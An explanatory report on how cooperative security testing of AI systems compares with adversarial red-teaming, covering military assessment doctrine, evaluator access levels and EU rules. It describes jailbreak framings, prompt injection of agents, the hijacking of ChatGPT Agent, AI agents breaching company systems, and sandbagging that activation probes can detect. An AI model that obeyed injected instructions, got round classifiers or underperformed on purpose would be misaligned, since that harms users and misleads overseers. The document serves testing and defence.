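# Cooperative security testing of AI systems with developers compared with adversarial red-teaming

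## What security testing of an AI system examines

Security testers look for ways people could misuse an AI system or turn it against its own users. Most such systems are built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. The model's developer, the company that trains it, adds safeguards, which include anything that stops misuse, from the model's own refusals to account closures. Testers try to get past the safeguards and report what worked and how much effort it took. In cooperative testing, the developer gives them information and access that an outside attacker would lack. Adversarial testing shows what an attacker could achieve under realistic conditions.

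Much of this work is called red-teaming. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to military war games, in which American "blue teams" faced enemy "red teams", and then to cybersecurity, where a red team is a group of skilled hackers who try to break into a target. The term is used more loosely in AI. Participants at a workshop that CSET held in December 2024 generally took red-teaming to involve adversarial methods, but some people in the field think it need not. Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserve the term for evaluation by third parties, which would exclude a developer's own staff. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through the evidence that an imaginary developer might offer for its safeguards, allows employees, contractors and outside users on the red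 team. What these uses have in common is a structured attempt to find flaws by attacking a system, regardless of who makes the attempt or how much help they get.

### The layers of a deployed system

Security testing of an AI system centres on the model. Developers use feedback on its answers, from people or other AI models, to train it to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's Gemini models, describes this training as the first line of defence against misuse, but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse.

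For that reason developers add classifiers, which are separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block the harmful ones. For example, suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never reveal how a crime novel ends. A second, smaller model could read every question and draft answer, score each for the likelihood of a spoiler, and hold back the reply if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more spoilers, but it also blocks questions from customers who only want to know whether a book is gruesome. Developers face the same trade-off with real harms. Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models had, so its classifiers can block some requests that may be innocent, as IT Brief New Zealand reported.

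Classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, the most capable ones. They add delay and use more computing power because another model has to read all the text. Classifiers that instead read the main model's activations, the numbers inside it as it works, need less computing power. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to GPT-5.6's defences against cyber abuse. OpenAI also looks for abuse in past use of its models and bans accounts, but these outermost layers of defence work more slowly.

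Suppose someone asks a chatbot with all these layers for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. An input classifier reads the request first and, if the wording is plain, flags it. Depending on the product, the system may then refuse or pass the request to a weaker model. SecurityWeek reported when Fable 5 came out in June 2026 that its requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. If the person disguises the request well enough to get it past the input classifier, the main model's training may still lead it to decline. If it starts to answer, an output classifier can cut the text off midway. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI models in use, records that Anthropic's servers can end a reply this way and signal the refusal to the customer's software. Even if the whole answer gets through, earlier failed attempts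 may have left flags on the account, and a reviewer who finds forty of them from one afternoon has good reason to close it.

Developers stack safeguards because no single one is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review for policymakers, explains that if one fails, the others may still succeed. For example, if a request had a one-in-ten chance of slipping past each of three layers, and the failures were independent, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping past all three. But an attacker tries to make the failures coincide by looking for one way to disguise a request that gets it past every layer. Testers therefore have to attack the whole stack, not just multiply the results for separate layers.

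AI agents, which can act for a user by browsing the web, opening files or filling in forms, give an attacker more targets than a system that only answers questions. An agent's tools, and the computers and accounts they can reach, become part of the system under test. OpenAI's software kit for building agents offers checks on inputs, outputs and tool use, but according to *Beyond Training* the company that builds the application has to write the actual rules. Two products that run on the same model can therefore differ considerably in how well they resist attack. CSET found that most red-teaming exercises nonetheless test a model in isolation, partly because testers have limited time. These exercises miss weaknesses in how the model interacts with the services around it.

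### Four questions a test can ask

People often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a system to learn what it can do. CSET regards this as a source of confusion. Readers can mistake a result about a model's capabilities for a result about how well its developer has guarded it.

Testers use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, to learn what a model can do without safeguards. In the bookshop example, this would be a chatbot that had processed the same novels but had not been trained to withhold the endings. If the ordinary chatbot doesn't reveal the murderer's name, testers can ask this version to find out whether the ordinary one is well guarded or lacks the information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company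 gave government testers helpful-only versions, which let them measure capabilities and score the harmfulness of outputs more precisely. CSET suggests that any exercise about a model's defences should perhaps include an unguarded version for comparison.

Security testing also examines whether someone can get past the safeguards. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer who can't get a bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer in a novel might ask it for a school play in which the detective explains the case. This is an ordinary jailbreak if it works for one novel, and a universal jailbreak if it works for nearly every novel in the shop. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of harmful requests, so they are far more useful to an attacker, who has to find one only once. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks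 in cybersecurity, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, therefore includes breadth as one of its four measures, along with how much capability the attacker gains.

People disagree about how much a technique must achieve to count as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of the model's outputs on sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts did not demonstrate a true jailbreak, which would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as bioweapons development. Both sides could be describing the same outputs accurately. A developer can reduce this kind of disagreement by fixing the list of forbidden requests in advance. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, experts on the threat write a set of misuse requests, and the developer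 plots how many each red-teamer fulfils against the time that person has spent evading the safeguards. This measures the effort required, which is more informative than a yes-or-no result.

In both of those cases testers treat the user as the possible attacker, but with agents they ask whether an outsider can hijack the agent, which may make the user the victim. The attacker usually does this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. A harmless example would be a recipe page with a hidden line that tells a shopping agent to order ten kilos of onions. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team combined two ordinary software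 flaws with a hijacking attack, which worked in about half of its attempts. Under certain circumstances, the attack would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

OpenAI fixed those flaws within one business day. Checking whether a fix works requires another round of attacks. A bookshop that blocks requests framed as school plays has gained little if requests framed as film scripts still get through. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the one exploit. OpenAI measured improvements to its monitoring against a collection of universal jailbreaks that testers had already found.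 This is a sensible check against old attacks coming back, but it doesn't show how the system would fare against new ones. Red-teaming results also become outdated as the model, its safeguards and the people attacking it change.

### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams do some of the attacking, and outside testers, including contractors, do more. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing over three campaigns for the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in addition to its work with governments.

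The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of two government institutes that recur in the published record. It is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after release. In mid-2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. In July 2026 it moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office as part of a reorganisation announced in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work with developers is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems.

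CAISI, the American counterpart, belongs to the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. By November 2026 it had taken the name in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although the assessments on its site still use the old one. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

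Non-profit evaluators do related work. Anthropic names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) among the independent organisations that have tested its models. Companies also pay members of the public, known as bounty hunters, for reports of flaws. In Anthropic's experience, public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports from a wide range of people, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. Other researchers, such as Pliny the Liberator, have no arrangement with the developer. They use the product as any customer can and publish what they choose.

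Apart from skill, these testers differ most in how much of the system they can see. A developer's own engineer can look up how a classifier works, while an uninvited researcher sees only the system's responses and may not know which layer stopped an attempt. Published information only partly fills this gap because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Government teams get the access each developer chooses to give them, which can change. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving UK AISI early versions of its classifiers and direct access to their scores. A year later, it withheld a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute until after release, as reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

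Access of this kind affects what testers find. UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards with non-public tools, and OpenAI turned off its account-ban system for the test. OpenAI says this let the team find some failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. A team without that help might have found nothing in the same system, and CSET warns that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there is none.

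## What makes a test cooperative or adversarial

US military testers formalized the distinction between cooperative and adversarial testing before it became common in AI. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, ordered a Cooperative Vulnerability and Penetration Assessment and an Adversarial Assessment for every system under its oversight that exchanges data in both directions with an outside network (*Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs*, 2014). Operational tests check whether a unit can do its job with a system in realistic conditions, whereas developmental tests help engineers find problems while they are still building it. The Pentagon kept both assessments in its *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* of February 2025, which absorbed a 2018 version of the procedures. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Survivability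 Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025) shows how the Navy's operational test force applies them.

### The two military assessments

In the cooperative assessment, testers try to find all of a system's significant vulnerabilities and judge the risk that someone will exploit them. The people who run the system know about the test. OPTEVFOR requires full access for the testers, who work with the system's owners, operators and engineers. They read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff and run automated scans. They also try to crack passwords and use exploitation tools, which are programs that turn a flaw into a break-in. The assessment is cooperative because the testers get help, but they can still attack the system as aggressively as an intruder would.

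DOT&E set the minimum data that testers must collect. Testers check a list of ordinary protections, such as whether administrators promptly remove unneeded accounts and back up data. They describe each vulnerability and give it a severity code. For each attempted break-in, they record the technique, the starting point, the time it took and whether it worked. They also grade its difficulty. "Low" means that someone without formal training could do it, "medium" means that it takes some training and material support, and "high" means that it takes the best training and ample support, as a nation state would have. The cooperative assessment therefore produces an estimate of which attackers could use a flaw before anyone plays the part of an attacker.

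Under the 2025 guidebook, defenders in the cooperative assessment record how they would respond but do not act. Suppose the Navy is testing a system that orders spare parts for ships, and a defender sees a tester copying a file of passwords. The defender writes down that he would disconnect the machine, but leaves it connected. The tester can keep looking for other flaws, and the evaluators still learn that the defender noticed the copying.

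The adversarial assessment tests whether a unit can still carry out its mission with the system while under attack. A team certified by the National Security Agency plays the attacker and imitates a threat that the intelligence community has validated. Ordinary users carry out a representative mission with the expected traffic on the network, and the defenders include people elsewhere who would normally help protect it. Unlike in the cooperative assessment, the defenders respond to attacks, so an alert defender can stop one that would have worked there.

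Testers must still record each attack, its difficulty and its success, along with how long defenders take to detect each intrusion, how long they take to contain it, and how long the unit needs to restore what it lost. DOT&E wanted testers to express the damage in the measures that evaluators already use for the system's performance. In the spare-parts example, that might be the share of orders that reach the right ship on time. If testers can't measure the effect on the mission directly, experts rate it as minor, major or severe.

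The same flaw can look different in the two assessments. A forgotten administrator's account would probably be a serious finding in the cooperative assessment, because anyone who got hold of it could change every order. In the adversarial assessment, the attackers might use the account and find that a storekeeper queries the first odd order within ten minutes, or they might redirect parts unnoticed for a week. A list of vulnerabilities can't show which outcome is likely, because that depends on the people and procedures around the software.

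### Why the cooperative assessment comes first

The guidebook puts the cooperative assessment first and leaves time to fix flaws before the adversarial assessment begins. DOT&E had already told the services' test agencies to share their results so that deficiencies could be corrected, and its planning checklist included whether the team would report separately before the adversarial assessment. This order is partly meant to make good use of the attackers' time. A skilled team with a few days on a ship would learn little by exploiting a flaw that everyone already knew about. If the owners fix it first, the attackers have to show what is possible against the system as the Navy means to use it.

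The cooperative assessment also replaces an attacker's long reconnaissance. A foreign intelligence service may study a target for months before it does anything noticeable, but testers work to a schedule. DOT&E therefore let the attacking team use as much of the cooperative assessment's data as necessary when it had too little chance to scout for itself or had to be sure of covering every critical vulnerability. OPTEVFOR turns the findings into "storyboards", planned attacks from the position of an insider, an outsider or a "nearsider" (roughly, someone with physical access but no account). OPTEVFOR prefers to run both assessments on the same equipment. In the past, when the cooperative assessment took place outside the operational environment, for example in a laboratory, the adversarial one took longer because the team had to recheck the earlier findings.

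When attackers start with a list of weaknesses, the test can't show how hard those weaknesses would have been to discover, or whether defenders would have noticed someone looking for them. The adversarial assessment still gives good evidence about what happens once an attacker knows where to strike, but its timings don't measure the length of a whole real attack.

Testers can skip further steps with a "white card", a simulated event. For example, the test director might hand the defenders a card telling them to assume that an intruder now controls the storekeeper's computer. DOT&E allowed white cards when a system was too fragile or too important to attack for real, or when the attackers had failed to get in but evaluators still wanted to see how the system would react. It said testers should use the cards only when necessary, and it required them to log each one and the time they issued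 it. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes white cards more broadly as a way to skip parts of an attack and concentrate on the parts that interest the people concerned.

A result that depends on a white card may show that defenders need six hours to notice an intruder who is already inside, but it gives no evidence that an intruder could get in. AI developers do something similar when they switch off a layer of safeguards for testers, as OpenAI did with its account bans for UK AISI. The result then doesn't show when that layer would have stopped them. A developer could recover some of this information by following the defenders' example in the cooperative assessment and logging when it would have closed the account.

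### Whether newer guidance has replaced the guidebook

The Pentagon intended the 2025 guidebook as interim guidance. OPTEVFOR describes it as valid until the release of joint guidance for developmental and operational testing. The two Pentagon offices responsible for those kinds of testing had already presented a common approach in a webinar hosted by CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity. The process then had six phases, and the last two were the cooperative and adversarial assessments.

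The joint guidance seems not to have appeared by March 2026. The manual that the Department of War put into effect in February covers only developmental testing and states that such testing does not replace operational tests. The 5 March entry in the change record of the department's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) also refers to that manual and to a guidebook on developmental testing. In the same month, DOT&E still promised in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals. The Navy's October 2025 handbook uses both of the 2025 guidebook's assessments, so these remain the best description of the military design.

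Developmental testers no longer label whole phases as cooperative or adversarial. DAU, the Pentagon's university for acquisition staff, announced that new policy would retire the six phases along with the terms "cooperative vulnerability identification" and "adversarial cybersecurity DT&E", the names for the developmental versions of the two stages. Under the 2026 manual, testers use both cooperative and adversarial tactics from early in a system's life, and they collaborate with others on the adversarial ones to make the most of limited testing time. Planning both in one test is often called "purple team testing", from the red of the attackers and the blue of the defenders. The Department of War warns testers to keep the two activities from interfering with each other. For instance, an engineer who restarts a server to inspect it may cut off the access of a colleague who had just broken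 into it.

### Three questions behind the two words

According to the 2025 guidebook, "adversarial" describes only the focus of the assessment, not whether the testers are on good terms with the system's owners or how much the owners have told them. It helps to consider separately the testers' relationship with the developer, what they know, and whether their test imitates a real attacker.

Testers' relationship with the developer can range from employment to open hostility. Navy testers are on friendly terms with the developer even in the adversarial assessment. The office responsible for the system pays for the test. About thirty days beforehand, the attacking team visits the site to explain what it will do, hear concerns, and find out where it can connect its equipment. Planners also agree on parts of the system that are off-limits. Testers can be on good terms with developers and still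 be independent. The Department of War requires test teams to be independent of the system's development but expects them to work with its developers where appropriate.

Security researchers usually describe testers' knowledge and access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, testers see only a system's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals or the scores that safeguards assign, and white-box access lets testers see and change everything, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). A tester's level of access often corresponds to their relationship with the developer, but not always. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has white-box access, even with no connection to the developer. A contractor hired by the developer to attack its chatbot through the public website may have only black-box access.

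How realistic a test is depends on which attacker it is meant to imitate. A disgruntled engineer would know the system in detail, which is why the Navy's storyboards include insiders. A stranger with a stolen credit card wouldn't, unless he could work out the details with enough time. A tester who knows nothing about a system and has one afternoon to attack it is also a poor imitation of a criminal group that can work on it all year.

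Tests also vary in how realistic they are. The Navy's own red team may attack only on site until its division builds the infrastructure for remote attacks, so it needs another certified team to play a remote intruder. If testers have to use a laboratory instead of a ship, the test is less realistic still. Neither limit affects the testers' relationship with the owners or how many documents they have read.

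Whether a test is cooperative or adversarial is a separate question from whether it is white-box or black-box. Cooperative tests are often white-box and adversarial tests black-box, since owners who cooperate tend to hand over documents and real attackers tend to lack them. But in the Navy's adversarial assessment, the attackers work from findings that testers made with full access. Treating the two distinctions as the same would also lead readers to expect a black-box result to show what a real attacker could do, when it may only show what one uninformed tester managed in the time available.

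A test can be both cooperative and adversarial, because whether the developer helps is a separate question from whether the test shows what a realistic attacker could achieve. In the Navy's test, for example, a well-briefed team attacks a working ship with live defenders. A test can also be neither, as when someone pastes last year's published jailbreaks into a public chatbot. That person gets no help from the developer and doesn't imitate a determined attacker, who would change the wording after the first refusal.

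Early US policy on AI treated red-teaming as both cooperative and adversarial. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI", and described dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the combination is still common. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, both attack models with help from the companies that make them.

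Much of the disagreement about the term "red-teaming" comes from people defining it by different criteria. Spring and Bawa reserve it for third parties, so their criterion is the testers' relation to the developer. The participants in CSET's workshop who required adversarial methods defined it by technique, and would presumably accept a company's own staff as testers. Neither criterion specifies what the testers should know. Readers who are told only that a model "underwent red-teaming" therefore lack most of what they need to interpret the result.

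### Hard cases

The labels are hardest to apply when a test looks cooperative in one respect and adversarial in another. The table shows a preliminary classification of five such cases.

| Case | Relation to the developer | What the testers know | Imitation of a real attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-house red team | Employees | Potentially everything | Only if they restrict themselves to an attacker's means |
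| Bug bounty under a confidentiality agreement | Invited and bound by contract | Often little more than a customer | Fairly close, within the rules of the programme |
| Government team with inside documents | Independent, but helped | A great deal | Depends on how they use the documents |
| Uninvited jailbreak posted online | None | Public information and the system's responses | A real outsider, though perhaps with other aims than a criminal's |
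| Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems | Disputed | No reported inside help | Close, but with the company as the target |

An in-house red team has the closest relation to the developer, but it can run either cooperative or adversarial tests. Its members might spend Monday reading a classifier's code to find requests that it would miss. On Tuesday they might try to get a forbidden answer using only an ordinary customer account. Tuesday's test imitates an outsider more closely, but not perfectly, because they still know what they read on Monday. If they succeed, they should at least record which of their ideas came from inside knowledge. A colleague who has never seen the code could then try to get the same result.

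The Department of War lists bug bounties, including classified ones, among its types of developmental test, so a crowd of hackers can be part of an official programme. A confidentiality agreement alone doesn't determine whether a bounty is cooperative or adversarial, because it mainly restricts what the hunters may disclose and needn't give them any information about the system. The terms vary from one programme to another. If the hunters attack the public product with a customer's access, the bounty is close to adversarial testing with permission. If the developer gives them an unreleased model or explains how its safeguards work, the bounty is also cooperative testing.

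A government team with inside documents most resembles the Navy's attackers, because it doesn't work for the developer but has information an outsider would lack. Suppose the documents show that a classifier reads only the first part of a long message, and the team uses this to get a harmful request past it. The flaw is real, but the team hasn't shown how long an outsider would take to find it. An outsider might need an hour of trial and error, or might never find it. The team could investigate this by giving the finished product to a second group that hasn't seen the documents. It could also argue that a patient attacker would find the flaw eventually, as the Navy does in effect when it uses the cooperative assessment in place of reconnaissance. That argument is stronger for a flaw that shows up in the system's responses than for one visible only in the code.

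An uninvited jailbreak posted online has the opposite strengths. Its author is an outsider attacking the real product with all its safeguards switched on, and needs no white card. But a screenshot usually lacks most of what military evaluators would ask for. It may not show how many attempts failed, how long the work took, what skill it needed, or whether the answer would have helped anyone do harm. The author may also have chosen a request because it would look alarming online, rather than because a criminal would need the answer. These gaps explain much of the argument over Pliny the Liberator's posts about Fable 5.

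The case of the security startup Cathedral is the most awkward because its target differed from those in the other cases. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) that Cathedral's researchers had used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to Cathedral, this took less than 12 hours and gave the agents access to salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations.

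Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken the rules of its bug bounty and overstated the risk, while Cathedral said that it had followed the standards of security research. The Department of War settles questions of permission before a developmental test by having the system's owner and the testers review an agreement on rules of engagement, which lists approved targets and things the team must not touch. A similar agreement would probably have prevented the dispute over permission, but it would also have made the exercise less like a real intrusion, since the owner would have known about it in advance.

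Cathedral's entry was highly realistic because the researchers attacked systems in actual use, and Anthropic's account of what they reached confirms that they got in. But they tested the company rather than its model. The AI agents were the attackers' tools, so their success gives no evidence about whether a user could talk Claude into helping with a crime. It is relevant to the risk that an intruder might steal a model's weights and run the model without the safeguards around it. According to Anthropic, the researchers did not get that far.

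## The access that cooperative testing requires

How much cooperative testers can find depends on what the developer lets them see and do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The paper covers tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, but people who test safeguards need much the same things. It draws on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, so it may have missed arrangements that companies keep private.

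### What testers can do with the model

Testers without special access can test only the commercial product, after its release. Its safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and request limits may leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. By the time they find something dangerous, the public already has access to the model.

A developer that gives testers black-box access before release can still act on what they find. Charnock and colleagues count several extra permissions as black-box because none of them exposes the model's inner workings. A helpful-only version lets testers measure what the model can do without first getting past its refusals. A switch for the classifiers lets them send the same request with the classifiers on and off to learn whether a classifier or the model itself stopped it.

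Testers may also get the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which it writes out before answering. The trace may show that the model worked out an answer and then chose to withhold it, or that it misunderstood the question, neither of which testers could see from a refusal alone. But models don't always write down everything that affects their answers, as Anthropic cautioned in September 2026, so testers can't treat a trace as a full record.

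With grey-box access, testers see some of the numbers behind the outputs, most simply classifier scores. Suppose the bookshop's spoiler classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.8. A customer who tries two wordings sees only two refusals. A tester might see that one scored 0.99 and the other 0.81, and would know that the second had nearly got through. The tester can then use the scores to improve an attack step by step instead of guessing as the customer must.

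Log-probabilities help testers measure rare behaviour. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the name of the murderer in a novel is three tokens long, and a bookshop's chatbot gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 at each step. The chance of it writing the full name is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A tester who can only read answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing the name in 100 attempts, and might conclude that the chatbot doesn't know it. A tester who can see the log-probabilities of those tokens can calculate the figure directly. However, the figure covers only that exact wording, and the chatbot could also reveal the murderer without using the name.

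Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, lets testers remove refusals or bring out abilities that ordinary requests don't reach. This gives a better estimate of the most the model could do for an attacker, which matters especially when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights. Testers have to choose their examples carefully, because examples that contain the answers may teach the model a new ability instead of revealing one it already had.

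Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of the model's activations as grey-box access. White-box testers can see and change all the activations. They also get the gradients, which show how a small change to any number inside the model would alter its output. With these, they can calculate which changes bring the model closer to a forbidden answer instead of trying thousands of wordings. They can also search the activations for signs that the model is lying, define their own goals for fine-tuning, and test the classifiers separately from the model. Researchers have used such methods on models with public weights to find behaviour that ordinary prompting missed, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

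### What the developer can tell them

Design documents let testers target likely weaknesses. If the documents show that the bookshop's classifier reads only English, for example, a tester can start with questions in French. Error rates and thresholds show where the developer already expects some harmful requests to get through.

Testers also need to know how a model will run. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may forbid a subject that the model would otherwise discuss. A list of the model's tools shows what it could do beyond writing text. Information about the training data, such as which topics the developer filtered out, suggests what the model is likely to know.

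A developer's internal test results let outsiders compare their findings with the company's and look for mistakes in either. For example, a developer might report only tests run with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a jailbreak. Full transcripts can also show whether a model did badly because it lacked an ability or because the company tested it poorly. OpenAI once gave METR much less information, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Evaluators might learn of a serious conflict from such a statement, but they can't use it to check either set of results.

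### Why one kind of access can't replace another

Charnock and colleagues argue that documentation can't fully make up for restricted access to a model. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. Even with the entire training dataset, testers would find a backdoor very hard to detect through ordinary requests, because they would have to happen to use the trigger. Access to the model's internals makes the search easier.

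Other kinds of access are less useful if testers have little time. For example, 500 pages of documents don't help much if testers must reach a verdict in five days. Testers who have one to three weeks can usually try basic prompts and public benchmarks, and they tend to find only obvious flaws. With more time, they can build tests for the particular model, fix their own software and repeat failed runs. They can also check whether an alarming result was a fluke, which protects the developer from false alarms.

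Deeper access to the model can partly make up for limited time or documents. Testers who can see log-probabilities need fewer samples, so they can do more in a short test. A company that is reluctant to share its documents could offer more access to the model instead. Each of these substitutions works only for some kinds of flaw.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into levels, each of which includes everything in the levels before it.

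| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, reasoning traces and a switch for classifiers | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, statements about internal results, how the filters work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, log-probabilities and classifier scores | Tool configurations, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
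| AL3 | White-box, with activations, gradients and direct access to classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, when the decision to release depends on the results |

Even AL1, which is labelled "black-box", gives testers far more access than a customer has. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for companies. They say OpenAI and Anthropic set a precedent for parts of it in 2025 by giving classifier scores and design details to UK AISI and CAISI.

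The access-level labels are not yet defined consistently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but defines them differently. It places raw reasoning traces and system prompts in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues expect them in AL1. Two companies could therefore both advertise AL1 but give their testers quite different access, so a report on a test should list the actual permissions.

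### One refusal at each level

A tester with only an ordinary customer's access can't tell why a model declines a request. If the model declines to help with a difficult step in work on a dangerous pathogen, it may not know the answer, or its training, its system prompt or a classifier may have stopped it. It may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

At AL1, the tester switches the classifiers off and repeats the request. If the model now answers, a classifier was blocking the answer. If it still declines, the tester reads the system prompt for an instruction to avoid the subject, and the reasoning trace for signs that the model decided to refuse. The tester then gives the same request to the helpful-only version. If an expert in biology repeatedly judges its help correct and useful, the tester can conclude that the model has the ability and that a safeguard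 was blocking it.

A poor answer from the helpful-only version is harder to interpret. It suggests that the model lacks the ability, particularly if the developer filtered that area of biology out of the training data. But the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have picked up the knowledge from sources the filter missed. At AL1, the tester could fairly conclude only that the model didn't show the ability under the prompts they tried.

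At AL2, the tester can try harder to bring out the ability. Log-probabilities might show that the model assigns the correct answer a much higher probability than plausible wrong ones, even though it rarely writes it. The tester could also fine-tune the model on expert answers to related questions, but not to the one under test. If the model then gives useful help, the earlier failure was misleading. If it still fails after several serious attempts, the tester can say that an attacker with similar fine-tuning access and effort would probably fail too.

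At AL3, the tester can look for sandbagging more directly. If a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, detects the correct answer while the model writes a wrong one, there is good reason to suspect that the model is withholding the answer, although a model can hold information without being able to use it. The tester can also use gradients to search for internal changes that make the model give the answer, and read the full transcripts to see whether the company's own staff got further. If none of this reveals the ability, the evidence that the model lacks it is much stronger than at AL1.

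Deeper access therefore matters most when the model seems to lack the ability being tested. A tester who gets expert-level help from the helpful-only version at AL1 has already shown that the ability exists, and doesn't need gradients to confirm it. None of the levels shows how much work an outsider would need to get past the safeguards on the released product.

### What Europe asks for, and the time testers get

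The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, is the main official statement of what outside evaluators should receive. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones.

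Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess these models. According to a summary by Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, a company can skip this evaluation if its model is comparably safe to one already proved safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. If the evaluation goes ahead, the company must give the evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, reasoning traces and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

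The Code requires signatories to provide "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means for a particular model. It describes three kinds of measure that could qualify: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that the Code allows other interpretations. A regulator might point out that the Code's own examples include activations and gradients, and ask why a company should treat them as an experimental extra. The company could reply that the examples apply only where they suit the risk and the testing method.

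The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Of the two models, only Sonnet 4.5 came out after the Code, and its evaluators had about a quarter of the recommended time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 days.

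Evidence from later in 2026 doesn't suggest that testers have more time. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours for the security firm's pre-release evaluations, which involve at least thousands of simulations. That figure may describe a single round of tests rather than the whole period of access. A firm with ready-made simulations can do a lot in three days, but that still leaves little time to investigate an odd result. UK AISI had no time with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

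### Costs of access and ways to reduce them

Developers have reasons to be careful about granting this access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, which competitors would like to know. Leaked reports on a classifier's weak points would help criminals. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how between them.

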